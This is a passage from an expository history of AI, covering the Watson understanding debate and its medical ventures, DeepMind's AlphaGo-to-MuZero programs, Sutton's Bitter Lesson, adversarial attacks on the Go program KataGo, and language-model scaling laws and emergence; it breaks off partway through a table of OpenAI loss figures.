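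### Understanding and capability

John Searle responded to the match in the Wall Street Journal under the headline "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". In the argument, which Warthen quotes in *Just FYI*, Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English instruction book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to pass back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding any Chinese. Searle argues that Watson also manipulated symbols, and that "symbols are not meanings." He concludes that a computer cannot understand either, because it has nothing that he lacks in the room.

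In an interview that Durusau (2014) quotes in *Hofstadter on Watson and Siri*, Douglas Hofstadter described Watson as basically a text search algorithm connected to a database, like Google search. He thought it found text without understanding what the text meant, and called Watson impressive but "absolutely vacuous".

One reply is that both men were discussing understanding, whereas IBM had claimed only a capability. In Discover's *A Supercomputer Wins Jeopardy*, Ferrucci said that his goal was "to simply solve a task." The reply works well against Searle, because his example assumes that the person in the room answers as well as somebody who understands Chinese, which implies no difference in behavior. Even if Searle is right, a machine without understanding could in principle perform every intellectual task that people can, and would then meet a definition of AGI based on ability.

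If Hofstadter is right that Watson only found text, it should fail when no text contains the answer, or when a small change to a clue makes the familiar text misleading. Someone who understands the clue should cope with such a change. On the continuum view, these failures should become rarer as systems improve.

Watson's design gives Hofstadter some support, since Watson could rarely consider an answer it hadn't first found in its sources. But it did more than search. When the question was which country shares Chile's longest land border, simple search favored Bolivia because news reports had often covered a border dispute. Watson ranked Argentina higher, partly by using geographical data. It could also answer part of a clue and use the result to answer the rest. To work out which of the four countries without US diplomatic relations lay farthest north, Watson could first look for the four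 countries and then compare their locations, even if no single passage gave the answer.

Watson responded correctly to a clue about something on your wall that is right twice a day even when broken. An article in American Scientist left open whether the program had reasoned about 12-hour clocks or found the phrase in a list of riddles. Changing the clue could have helped to settle this. A stopped clock with a 24-hour dial is right once a day, and a 12-hour clock that runs backward at normal speed is right four times a day. A program that had only matched the riddle would probably give "twice" as the answer in both cases.

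Jennings wrote "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords" beneath his last answer, adapting a line from *The Simpsons*. A commenter on Language Log's *Could Watson parse a snowclone?* (2011) wondered whether Watson could have identified this as a joke. That would have been another test of capability, but the quiz did not include it. Melanie Mitchell told Discover that Watson would not become humanlike even if scaled up. Later language models could explain many jokes, but they were not scaled-up versions of Watson, so they do not show that she was wrong about it.

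### From quiz clues to medicine

Before the match, IBM had tested how well Watson's technology would adapt to another task. In 2008 the team gave the system TREC questions, and it got about 35 percent right, compared with more than 50 percent on Jeopardy. The researchers then added components from older programs that specialized in TREC questions and retrained the weighting on TREC examples. Within weeks the score was above 60 percent. When they repeated the experiment in 2010, the system got 51 percent before adaptation and 67 percent after.

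The rise from 35 to 51 percent before adaptation suggests that work on Jeopardy had made the system better at another task, as the continuum view predicts. The 2010 retraining also reused what the system had learned from Jeopardy questions, which is transfer in the strict sense. However, both tasks involved answering questions with short facts in English, and the best results required new components and new training.

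Medicine was a much harder test than Jeopardy. Watson had correctly identified narcolepsy from a clue during the match, and IBM planned to develop an assistant for physicians with Columbia University and the University of Maryland, possibly within 18 months. In September 2011 the insurer WellPoint arranged to use Watson to help doctors diagnose patients and choose treatments.

A quiz clue is one sentence with one agreed answer, while a patient's record may run to hundreds of pages, with abbreviations, gaps and contradictions, and specialists may disagree about the best treatment. IBM's engineers therefore needed new texts, training examples and ways of analyzing the input. Jeopardy's archives had supplied thousands of clues with correct answers, but no comparable answer key existed for cancer treatment, so experts had to create one, as they had for labelling parts of speech.

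Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained a product called Watson for Oncology, which hospitals in several countries adopted. In 2018 the news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations, and that the specialists had trained the program on a small number of invented patients. In one hypothetical case, the program recommended a drug that can cause serious bleeding for a lung cancer patient. As with the Toronto answer, a single fact should have ruled this out, because the patient was already bleeding severely.

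MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a separate Watson project, which ended in 2016 without reaching routine clinical use. University of Texas auditors criticized how the center bought and managed the system, and found that it did not work with the hospital's new electronic records. They said they were not judging its scientific merits, so the project's failure is only weak evidence that the underlying method could not work in medicine, though it does show how much had to be built anew for one hospital.

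In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Much of that business consisted of health databases and medical imaging software from companies IBM had bought. These products shared the Watson name but were not developed from the program that played Jeopardy, so the sale is better evidence about IBM's health business than about whether question answering can transfer to medicine.

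## One learning method for many games, 2013 to 2026

IBM's engineers had to rebuild much of Watson for each new job. In December 2013, researchers at DeepMind described a method that needed far less rebuilding. They used the same learning program on seven Atari 2600 video games and supplied only the screen image, the score and the list of possible actions. The program used reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and favoring those that led to reward. It beat earlier learning programs at six of the games and an expert human player at three. But the researchers trained a new neural network for each game, so the network that learned Breakout could not play Pong.

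Go was harder. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, trying to surround territory and capture each other's groups. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces, but all Go stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on the stones around it. Nobody had written a good evaluation function by hand, and programs without one played no better than strong amateurs.

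### AlphaGo's two networks and its search

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned its evaluation function from examples. Its policy network, which proposed moves, first trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players and learned to predict the next move correctly 57 percent of the time. It then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The value network, which scored positions, learned from self-play games to predict which side would win. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call the policy network a generator and the value network a verifier.

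A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search combined the two. The program runs many simulations from the current position. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, scores that position, and updates the average score of every move along the way. To decide which move to follow, the program adds a bonus to each move's average score. The bonus is large if the policy network likes the move and the search has seldom tried it. In a simple version, the bonus is the network's probability for the move, times the square root of the number of simulations so far, divided by one more than the number of times the search has tried the move. The following numbers are invented and describe a search after 100 simulations:

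| Move | Network's probability | Times tried | Average score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.30 | 24 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.10 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

The next simulation tries C, which has scored well so far even though the network gave it a low probability. If further simulations lowered C's average to 0.40, its total would fall below those of the other moves, and the search would go back to them. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

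AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. It examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue had. Its policy network does something like what Hubert Dreyfus called zeroing in, using only arithmetic. Programmers could not write down the steps for this, as Dreyfus said, but a program could learn to do it from examples.

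In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo surprised professional commentators with a move now known as Move 37. Its policy network had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, so imitation alone does not explain it. Search and self-play must have led AlphaGo to rate the move more highly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses such cases to argue that programs trained by reward can discover new knowledge rather than only recombine their training data. Move 37 is good evidence against the claim that learned patterns can only reproduce human play, though all of the new knowledge was about Go.

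### What each successor removed

AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, used no human games. A single network with two outputs replaced AlphaGo's two networks and started from random play. The program played against itself, using tree search to choose every move. The network then trained to match its move probabilities to the share of simulations the search had given each move, and its score for each position to the result of the game. For example, if the network gives three moves probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent, and the search divides its simulations 70, 20 and 10 percent, training shifts the network's probabilities toward the search's figures. If the network scored the position at 0.2, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the player went on to win, training also raises the score. The improved network makes the next search better, which gives the network better targets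 to train on.

Samuel's checkers program had also learned from its own look-ahead, but it only reweighted measures that Samuel supplied, while AlphaGo Zero's network developed its own. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. A larger version trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it, so the learned patterns depended heavily on search.

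AlphaZero, described by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed the restriction to one game. AlphaGo Zero had exploited the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value. Chess pawns move in only one direction, so the designers dropped this shortcut. They also allowed for draws. Otherwise they used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), except for the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. AlphaZero then played 100 games against a leading program in each game:

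| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

Critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory, no opening book and a fixed minute for each move. DeepMind later reported that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to a tournament's.

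AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but that took 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips generating practice games. One chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work. The full chess training lasted nine hours and used 44 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. The method replaced human examples with far more experience than any human gets, as the difference view predicts.

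MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, searches without using the rules of the game. AlphaZero had used them to work out the position after each imagined move. MuZero instead turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers and learns to predict how that list would change after each action. Training requires only that the list lead to accurate predictions of rewards, results and good moves, not that it correspond to the actual board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record across 57 Atari games. It still had to be given the legal moves in the current position and the outcome of each finished game.

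### Fewer positions, but not less computing

AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's selective search arguably more "human-like" and compare it to Shannon's 1950 proposal. AlphaZero is a type B program in Shannon's terms, and it avoided the main weakness of earlier ones because a learned network is much better than a handwritten rule at picking out moves worth considering. Even so, it searched about 5 million positions in a minute, about 100,000 times the 44 that de Groot's chess master considered.

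AlphaZero examined fewer positions but used far more computation to judge each one, so its total computation was not necessarily lower. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, estimates that running a comparable Go network on a single position takes about 2 billion operations. A network for the smaller chessboard needs fewer, but still far more than adding up handwritten features.

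The two programs also used their scores differently. Minimax passes a single position's score up the tree, so one badly wrong estimate can determine the choice of move. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search is less affected by the network's mistakes because it averages many scores, which lets errors cancel out. But learned evaluation can also help a search that doesn't average scores. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to their alpha-beta search, and the program became markedly stronger.

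### A general method is not a general system

AlphaZero is one method that produced three narrow systems. DeepMind trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, and a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. The networks' inputs and outputs also differ in size. The chess network covers 4,672 possible moves on an 8×8 board, and the shogi network covers 11,259 on a 9×9 board. Learning one game did not speed up learning another, so AlphaZero showed no transfer in the strict sense.

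The general method is still an advance over Deep Blue, whose engineers spent years building chess into its circuits. AlphaZero could become a champion at a new game given the rules and a few hours of computing. If the same were possible for every intellectual task, a large enough collection of narrow systems might do everything people can, even if none of them were general. But AlphaZero's method needs an exact simulation to practise in and a clear result to learn from. Board games provide both, while most jobs, like Marcus's example of charades, provide neither.

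In 2022, DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, to perform 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. But Gato learned mostly by imitating specialized programs that had already mastered their tasks. It showed that one network can hold many skills, which is different from using old skills to learn new ones.

In a January 2018 essay, Marcus also disputed the claim that these programs had started from a blank slate, arguing that their designers had built in a good deal of structure. The designers had programmed AlphaGo Zero to search a tree of possible moves, a method it did not learn from its training data. Its network also used convolution, which looks for the same local pattern everywhere on the board and suits Go particularly well. Marcus concluded that the programs' success supported the case for innate structure in AI.

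AlphaZero's designers listed the knowledge they built in. The network's layout matched the grid of the board. The program knew the rules, and its inputs and outputs encoded special moves such as castling. The designers used the typical number of legal moves to set how much the program explored, and the typical length of a game to set when a long one was stopped and called a draw. They said it had no other knowledge of any particular game. They also noted that chess suits a convolutional network less well than Go does, because the rules of chess vary across the board and a queen can cross the board in one move. AlphaZero's success at chess therefore weakens the suggestion that it depended on convolutional networks happening to suit Go.

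The two sides were partly talking about different things. The designers were right that nobody had taught the program strategy, and Marcus was right that people had chosen a way of thinking for it that suits games with exact rules and a clear winner. His point matters more for general intelligence, because a system that can do any task would have to handle problems for which nobody had chosen the right structure in advance.

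### How strength grows with compute

Jones measured how the performance of AlphaZero's method changes with additional computing power. He used Hex, in which players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Board size is easy to change, so he could vary the problem's difficulty as well as the network's size. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. Each version played 1,024 games against every other version for the same board size.

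Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. Doubling compute therefore adds about 150 points, which by the standard formula means winning about 70 percent of games. Jones rounds this to two-thirds and notes that a very simple model gives the same figure. In that model, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws two and the other draws one, each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three. Perhaps more compute simply gives a program more strategies to choose from, though Jones accepts that the match may be a coincidence.

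The compute needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold each time the board gained a row and a column, so a 9×9 board took about 120,000 times as much as a 3×3 board. The growth was regular enough that results on small boards accurately predicted results on larger ones. Jones had wondered whether performance would jump at some point, which might have meant that a network had learned a key insight, but he saw only smooth improvement. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar regularities, at least over part of the range, in Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers.

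Compute used in training can also replace compute used during play. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training let a program reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. A program that needed to examine 225 positions per move could therefore examine just one after 100 times as much training. Training happens once, while search is repeated at every move, so extra training uses less compute overall if the program will play many games. Developers of language models later faced the same choice.

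These results support the continuum view's claim that there are no thresholds, at least within a game. They do not support its other claim, that wins add up, because each board size had its own networks and no amount of compute enabled a Hex network to play anything else.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that can use more computation eventually outperform other methods by a large margin. In his account, researchers repeatedly try to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then stalls, and a simpler method based on search or learning overtakes it. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He wanted programs that could make discoveries as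 people do, instead of programs that contain what people have already discovered.

Sutton attributed this to computation getting steadily cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better hardware has multiplied the compute a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year for six decades. At that rate, a dollar buys nearly 60 times as much compute after ten years. A method that can use the extra compute will therefore tend to beat one that depends on people having new ideas about a particular problem.

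Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had led MIT's AI laboratory, replied within a week. He argued that the successful methods still relied on human ingenuity, but in a different place. People had designed convolution so that image programs would recognize an object wherever it appeared in a picture, and they designed new networks and training sets for each kind of problem. He also objected that such programs need far more examples than a child does and use a lot of power, and that chips were no longer improving as quickly as before. He thought a fair comparison should count everything a solution requires, including the human work.

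AlphaGo and its successors are Sutton's best evidence, because removing human games made the program stronger. Chess is a weaker example than he suggested, because Deep Blue relied on handwritten chess knowledge as well as search. KataGo, an open-source Go program released in 2019, also supports Brooks. Its developer, David Wu, kept AlphaZero's general approach but made many improvements, including some inputs designed specifically for Go. Together these made training several orders of magnitude more efficient than it was for ELF OpenGo, an earlier program. Sutton could answer that he always said built-in knowledge helps in the short run, but his claim is hard to test because his essay doesn't say how long the short run lasts.

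Genewein and colleagues also estimate that over the last decade, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, a faster gain than hardware provided. Most of the gain came from many small improvements. This supports Brooks's view that ingenuity still matters a great deal. It does not contradict Sutton if the improvements were to general methods, because he warned against building in knowledge of particular problems.

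Sutton disagreed with the many people who read "The Bitter Lesson" as an argument for training ever larger language models. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models use enormous amounts of computation but also absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge from text. They learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen if they act, and he thought they had no real goal by which to judge whether an action was right. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. AlphaGo Zero's victory over AlphaGo is the obvious precedent, but success is seldom as clearly defined in ordinary life as it is in Go. Sutton's position shows that someone can believe that general methods and more compute lead to intelligence while doubting that the best-known systems will achieve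 it.

### How a weak program beat a superhuman one

By 2022, KataGo was far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary used a form of AlphaZero's method, but it trained against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies.

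The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use, since a game of Go ends when both players pass. This worked in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, but almost never once KataGo searched even slightly. The researchers then blocked early passing and trained a second adversary, using about 14 percent as much compute as KataGo's training took.

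The second adversary found a deeper weakness. It builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could easily save the stones but does not notice the danger. For most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, often until one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo less than one might expect:

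| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already superhuman at 4,096 simulations, and at 10 million it can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Even with a billion simulations, it chose a losing move in each of five positions tested from games the adversary had won.

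The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public server. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat the adversary. Elo ratings are based on the assumption that such circles do not occur, so a high rating cannot rule out this kind of weakness.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo program on the server. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the same trick against several other leading Go programs. KataGo had been in wide use for about three years before the adversary exposed the weakness, and apparently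 nobody had found it in that time.

### Attempts at repair

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 percent of games against the repaired version at 4,096 simulations. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three kinds of defense more thoroughly.

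First, they attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more ring positions. Next, they had KataGo and an adversary take turns training against each other for nine rounds. Finally, because Wu had suggested that convolution might lead a network to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large groups, they trained a Go program with a transformer instead of a convolutional network. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top professionals.

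| Defended program | KataGo-style simulations per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The figure of 27 percent comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organization FAR.AI. Each defense worked against the attacks it had trained on but failed against new ones. The successful adversaries mostly used versions of the ring that differed in size or in the shape inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, and the defense is easy to teach to a novice. One adversary also found an unrelated "gift" trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. That adversary won 91 percent of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations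 but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

The repairs did make attacks harder. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, Pelrine beat the December 2023 version by hand when it played with almost no search, but the attack requires more precision as search increases and is hard for people to learn. In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, one commenter suggested that the later attacks resembled the horizon effect, because they delay the loss beyond the reach of the program's search. Wu replied that most of them were still attacks on a ring. Tseng et al. (2025), the version of the study published at a conference that year, still concludes that no defense withstood an adversary trained against it.

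The transformer failed too, so convolution is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself may seldom see positions it would not create. They also allow that the problem may lie with deep learning in general. In either case, KataGo seems to have learned a rule for judging groups that agrees with the correct one in nearly all the positions it saw in training but gives wildly wrong answers elsewhere. This is the shortcut learning that the difference view predicts, and it occurs in a program that is superhuman by every ordinary measure. More search and training made the failures rarer, as the continuum view predicts, but a beginner avoids them with almost no search.

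The comparison with people is not entirely fair. Nobody can make a frozen copy of a human champion and practise against it for millions of games, so human players may have undiscovered blind spots. But a professional who lost a ring of stones this way would watch for rings of any size or shape in the next game. KataGo does not learn while it plays. Even after developers retrained it on thousands of examples, it could still lose to a slightly different ring.

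## Predicting text at ever larger scale, 2018 to 2026

AlphaZero's method needed a new network for every game, but a single language model can attempt many tasks, even though its developers first train it only to predict the next piece of a text. OpenAI released its first such model, GPT, in June 2018. The company trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it a little further for each of 12 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. GPT set records on nine of them. GPT-2, released in 2019, could attempt some tasks without this extra training. GPT-3, released in 2020, could often pick up a task from a few examples given before the question.

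### How next-token prediction works

A program first splits the text into tokens, which are short words or parts of words. The network takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

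Developers score a trained model on held-out text, which they kept out of its training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 10 percent after "I", then gives "like" 60 percent and "chocolate" 5 percent. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.51 and 3.00. Their average, 1.94, is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss. Lower is better. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, about 7 here, which corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

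Predicting the next token is a narrow task, but text records the results of most kinds of intellectual work. A model has to multiply to reliably predict the token after "17 × 24 =", and it has to translate to reliably predict the next line of a French translation. It is unclear whether models learn to do these things or only memorize similar text.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on arithmetic when they introduced it in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020). The model got every two-digit addition problem right and 80 percent of the three-digit ones. The researchers searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so it can't have memorized most of the answers. Its mistakes often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting a calculation. But accuracy dropped to about 25 percent with four digits and 9 percent with five,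 so the model hadn't learned the general rule for addition, which works for numbers of any length.

### Prediction as compression

Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in "Perplexity and Intelligence" (November 2026) that modern AI mostly draws on one process, training a compressor on a very large amount of text. Predicting and compressing are equivalent because arithmetic coding, a standard technique, turns any predictor into a compressor. It uses about one bit for a token the model gave a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for one it gave a probability of 1/1,024. The length of the compressed file is therefore the model's total loss in bits. Anyone with a copy of the model can recover the text from the file.

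The argument that compression leads to intelligence depends on rules being shorter than lists of answers. Norvig's handshake formula, for example, takes less space than a long table. A model has to predict far more text than its weights can store, so training favors rules over lists, and rules also apply to new cases.

Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind found some support for this in "Language Modeling Is Compression" (2023). They used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress pieces of photographs to 43 percent of their original size and recordings of speech to 16 percent. PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound, compressed them to 59 and 30 percent. Something useful for text was evidently useful for pictures as well. But the comparison leaves out the size of the model, which is far larger than either conventional program. Chinchilla may also have been picking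 up repetition within each sample as it went along, which requires no knowledge of what the photograph shows.

A more serious objection is that loss is an average, so rare mistakes hardly affect it. KataGo's faulty rule for judging groups of stones gave the right answer in nearly every training position. Suppose a language model has a similar rule that fails on one token in a million, and that the model gives the right token a probability of one in a million when the rule fails. The mistake adds 13.8 to the loss on that token and about 0.000014 to the average. Replacing the rule with the correct one would therefore barely improve the model's compression. A model also lowers its loss by predicting the errors that people write. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a similar objection from researchers at Google DeepMind, that a low score does not prove accuracy.

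So the compression argument gives good reason to expect broad abilities from predicting text, but much less reason to expect those abilities to be reliable in unusual cases, where the difference view predicts failure.

### The claim that language models were already general

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig thought that a model with broad enough abilities counted as AGI. In "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" (Noema, October 2023), they predicted that people would come to see the leading models of that year, despite their flaws, as the first examples of AGI, just as ENIAC, built in 1945, is now seen as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Earlier systems did tasks their designers had chosen in advance, while the new models could discuss almost any topic, carry out many kinds of task in many languages, in some cases handle images as well as text, and follow instructions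 for jobs nobody had trained them to do. They treated generality as a scorecard with many entries, on which later systems would do better.

The comparison with ENIAC is weaker than it looks. Mathematicians can prove that a machine of ENIAC's type, given enough time and memory, can do any calculation that a later computer can, but nobody has a comparable proof that a 2023 language model could perform any intellectual task if it were larger or had more time. The two authors also limited their claim to tasks that people can pose and answer in words, with measurable results, which leaves out a good deal of ordinary work.

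In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independently published monograph, Kriuk (2026) grants that scale has given models an enormous range of tasks, but he distinguishes this range from the ability to adapt to new tasks without human help and the ability to change one's own structure to suit a problem. Models have the first ability only partly, because people still choose the prompts, the further training and the material that a model looks up. Kriuk thinks scale has contributed almost nothing to the second. He calls the result "broader narrow intelligence". His first criticism is fair, since learning new tasks is part of most definitions of AGI. Most definitions don't require the second ability, and Kriuk gives little reason to think that a general system must be able to change its structure, for example into a decision tree.

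Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were largely right about the models of 2023 if generality means the range of tasks a system can do. But if it means being able to learn whatever one doesn't yet know how to do, they had shown only that the models could follow new instructions, which may require nothing beyond what the models learned in training.

### Scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, reported in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" that loss falls predictably as developers add parameters (the network's adjustable weights), training text or compute. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent when text and compute were not in short supply. Some of these trends held as the quantity in question grew more than a millionfold. Developers could therefore train small models and forecast the loss of a large one before paying for it,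 much as Jones later did with Hex boards. Kaplan's team advised using most of any extra compute to train larger networks. For ten times the compute, they recommended a network 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that this advice was wrong. For "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022), they trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. They thought Kaplan's team had erred partly by not adjusting the training schedule to the amount of text, which made extra text look less useful than it was. To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about as much compute, but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

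They summed up their results in a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added because the network is finite, and the third is the loss added because the text is finite.

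In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, recovered much of the data from a chart in the paper and could not reproduce the formula. It fitted the data poorly, and its stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed that the program that did the fitting had stopped too soon. The corrected version is:

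L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The table applies both formulas to Chinchilla and to a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Chinchilla needed about 5.9 × 10^23 operations and the larger model would need 100 times as many.

| | Chinchilla, original | Ten times both, original | Chinchilla, corrected | Ten times both, corrected |
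|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for finite network | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Penalty for finite text | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Loss (rounded separately) | 1.937 | 1.814 | 1.974 | 1.886 |

Under the corrected formula, 100 times the compute lowers the loss by less than 0.09, which raises the probability that the model typically gives to the right token from about 14 to 15 percent. Most of the loss is a floor that no model can go below, though, and the extra compute removes more than half of the loss above it.

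The correction changes the practical advice very little. The original formula implied that a model of about 40 billion parameters was the best use of the compute, while two other methods in the same paper gave well over 60 billion. The corrected formula gives 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind used.

A language model's loss falls smoothly as computing power grows exponentially, with no threshold, much as Elo ratings rise for chess programs. People want a chess program to play better, which is what its rating measures, but hardly anyone wants slightly better next-token prediction for its own sake. The case for scaling therefore depends on what else improves when the loss falls.

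### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. The second largest of GPT-3's eight versions, with 13 billion parameters, could add or subtract two-digit numbers only about half the time and solved fewer than 10 percent of the harder arithmetic problems. The largest, with 175 billion, solved most of the three-digit problems. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' trend.

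Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) that the jumps mostly came from the scoring. If a ten-digit answer counts as right only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right 60 percent of the time produces a correct answer 0.6 percent of the time. At 90 percent per digit it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent per digit it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Steady improvement on individual digits therefore looks like a sudden ability to do arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic turned into smooth curves. They also found that more than 92 percent of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

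Du and colleagues defended a version of emergence in "Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" (2024). They compared models by loss instead of size. On some tests, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain value, after which they improved steadily. This happened even under scoring rules that gave partial credit.

The smooth curves support the continuum view's claim that there are no thresholds, and Du's results count somewhat against it. But even if Schaeffer's explanation is correct, an all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, since a program with one wrong line may not run. A partial-credit curve is also easy to draw once the larger models exist, but forecasting it requires knowing beforehand which task to measure and how. The next model's loss is therefore much easier to predict than its abilities.

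### OpenAI's loss figures

Until late 2026, the leading companies rarely published their models' loss. Pachocki's article gave OpenAI's figures for base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from the company's own code. He used code because the company relies most on those numbers. The figures are lower than Chinchilla's mainly because code is more predictable than web text, so the two cannot be compared.

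The table lists the values he discusses and the abilities he associates with them. The third column converts each value into the probability that the model typically gives the right token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | Abilities, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
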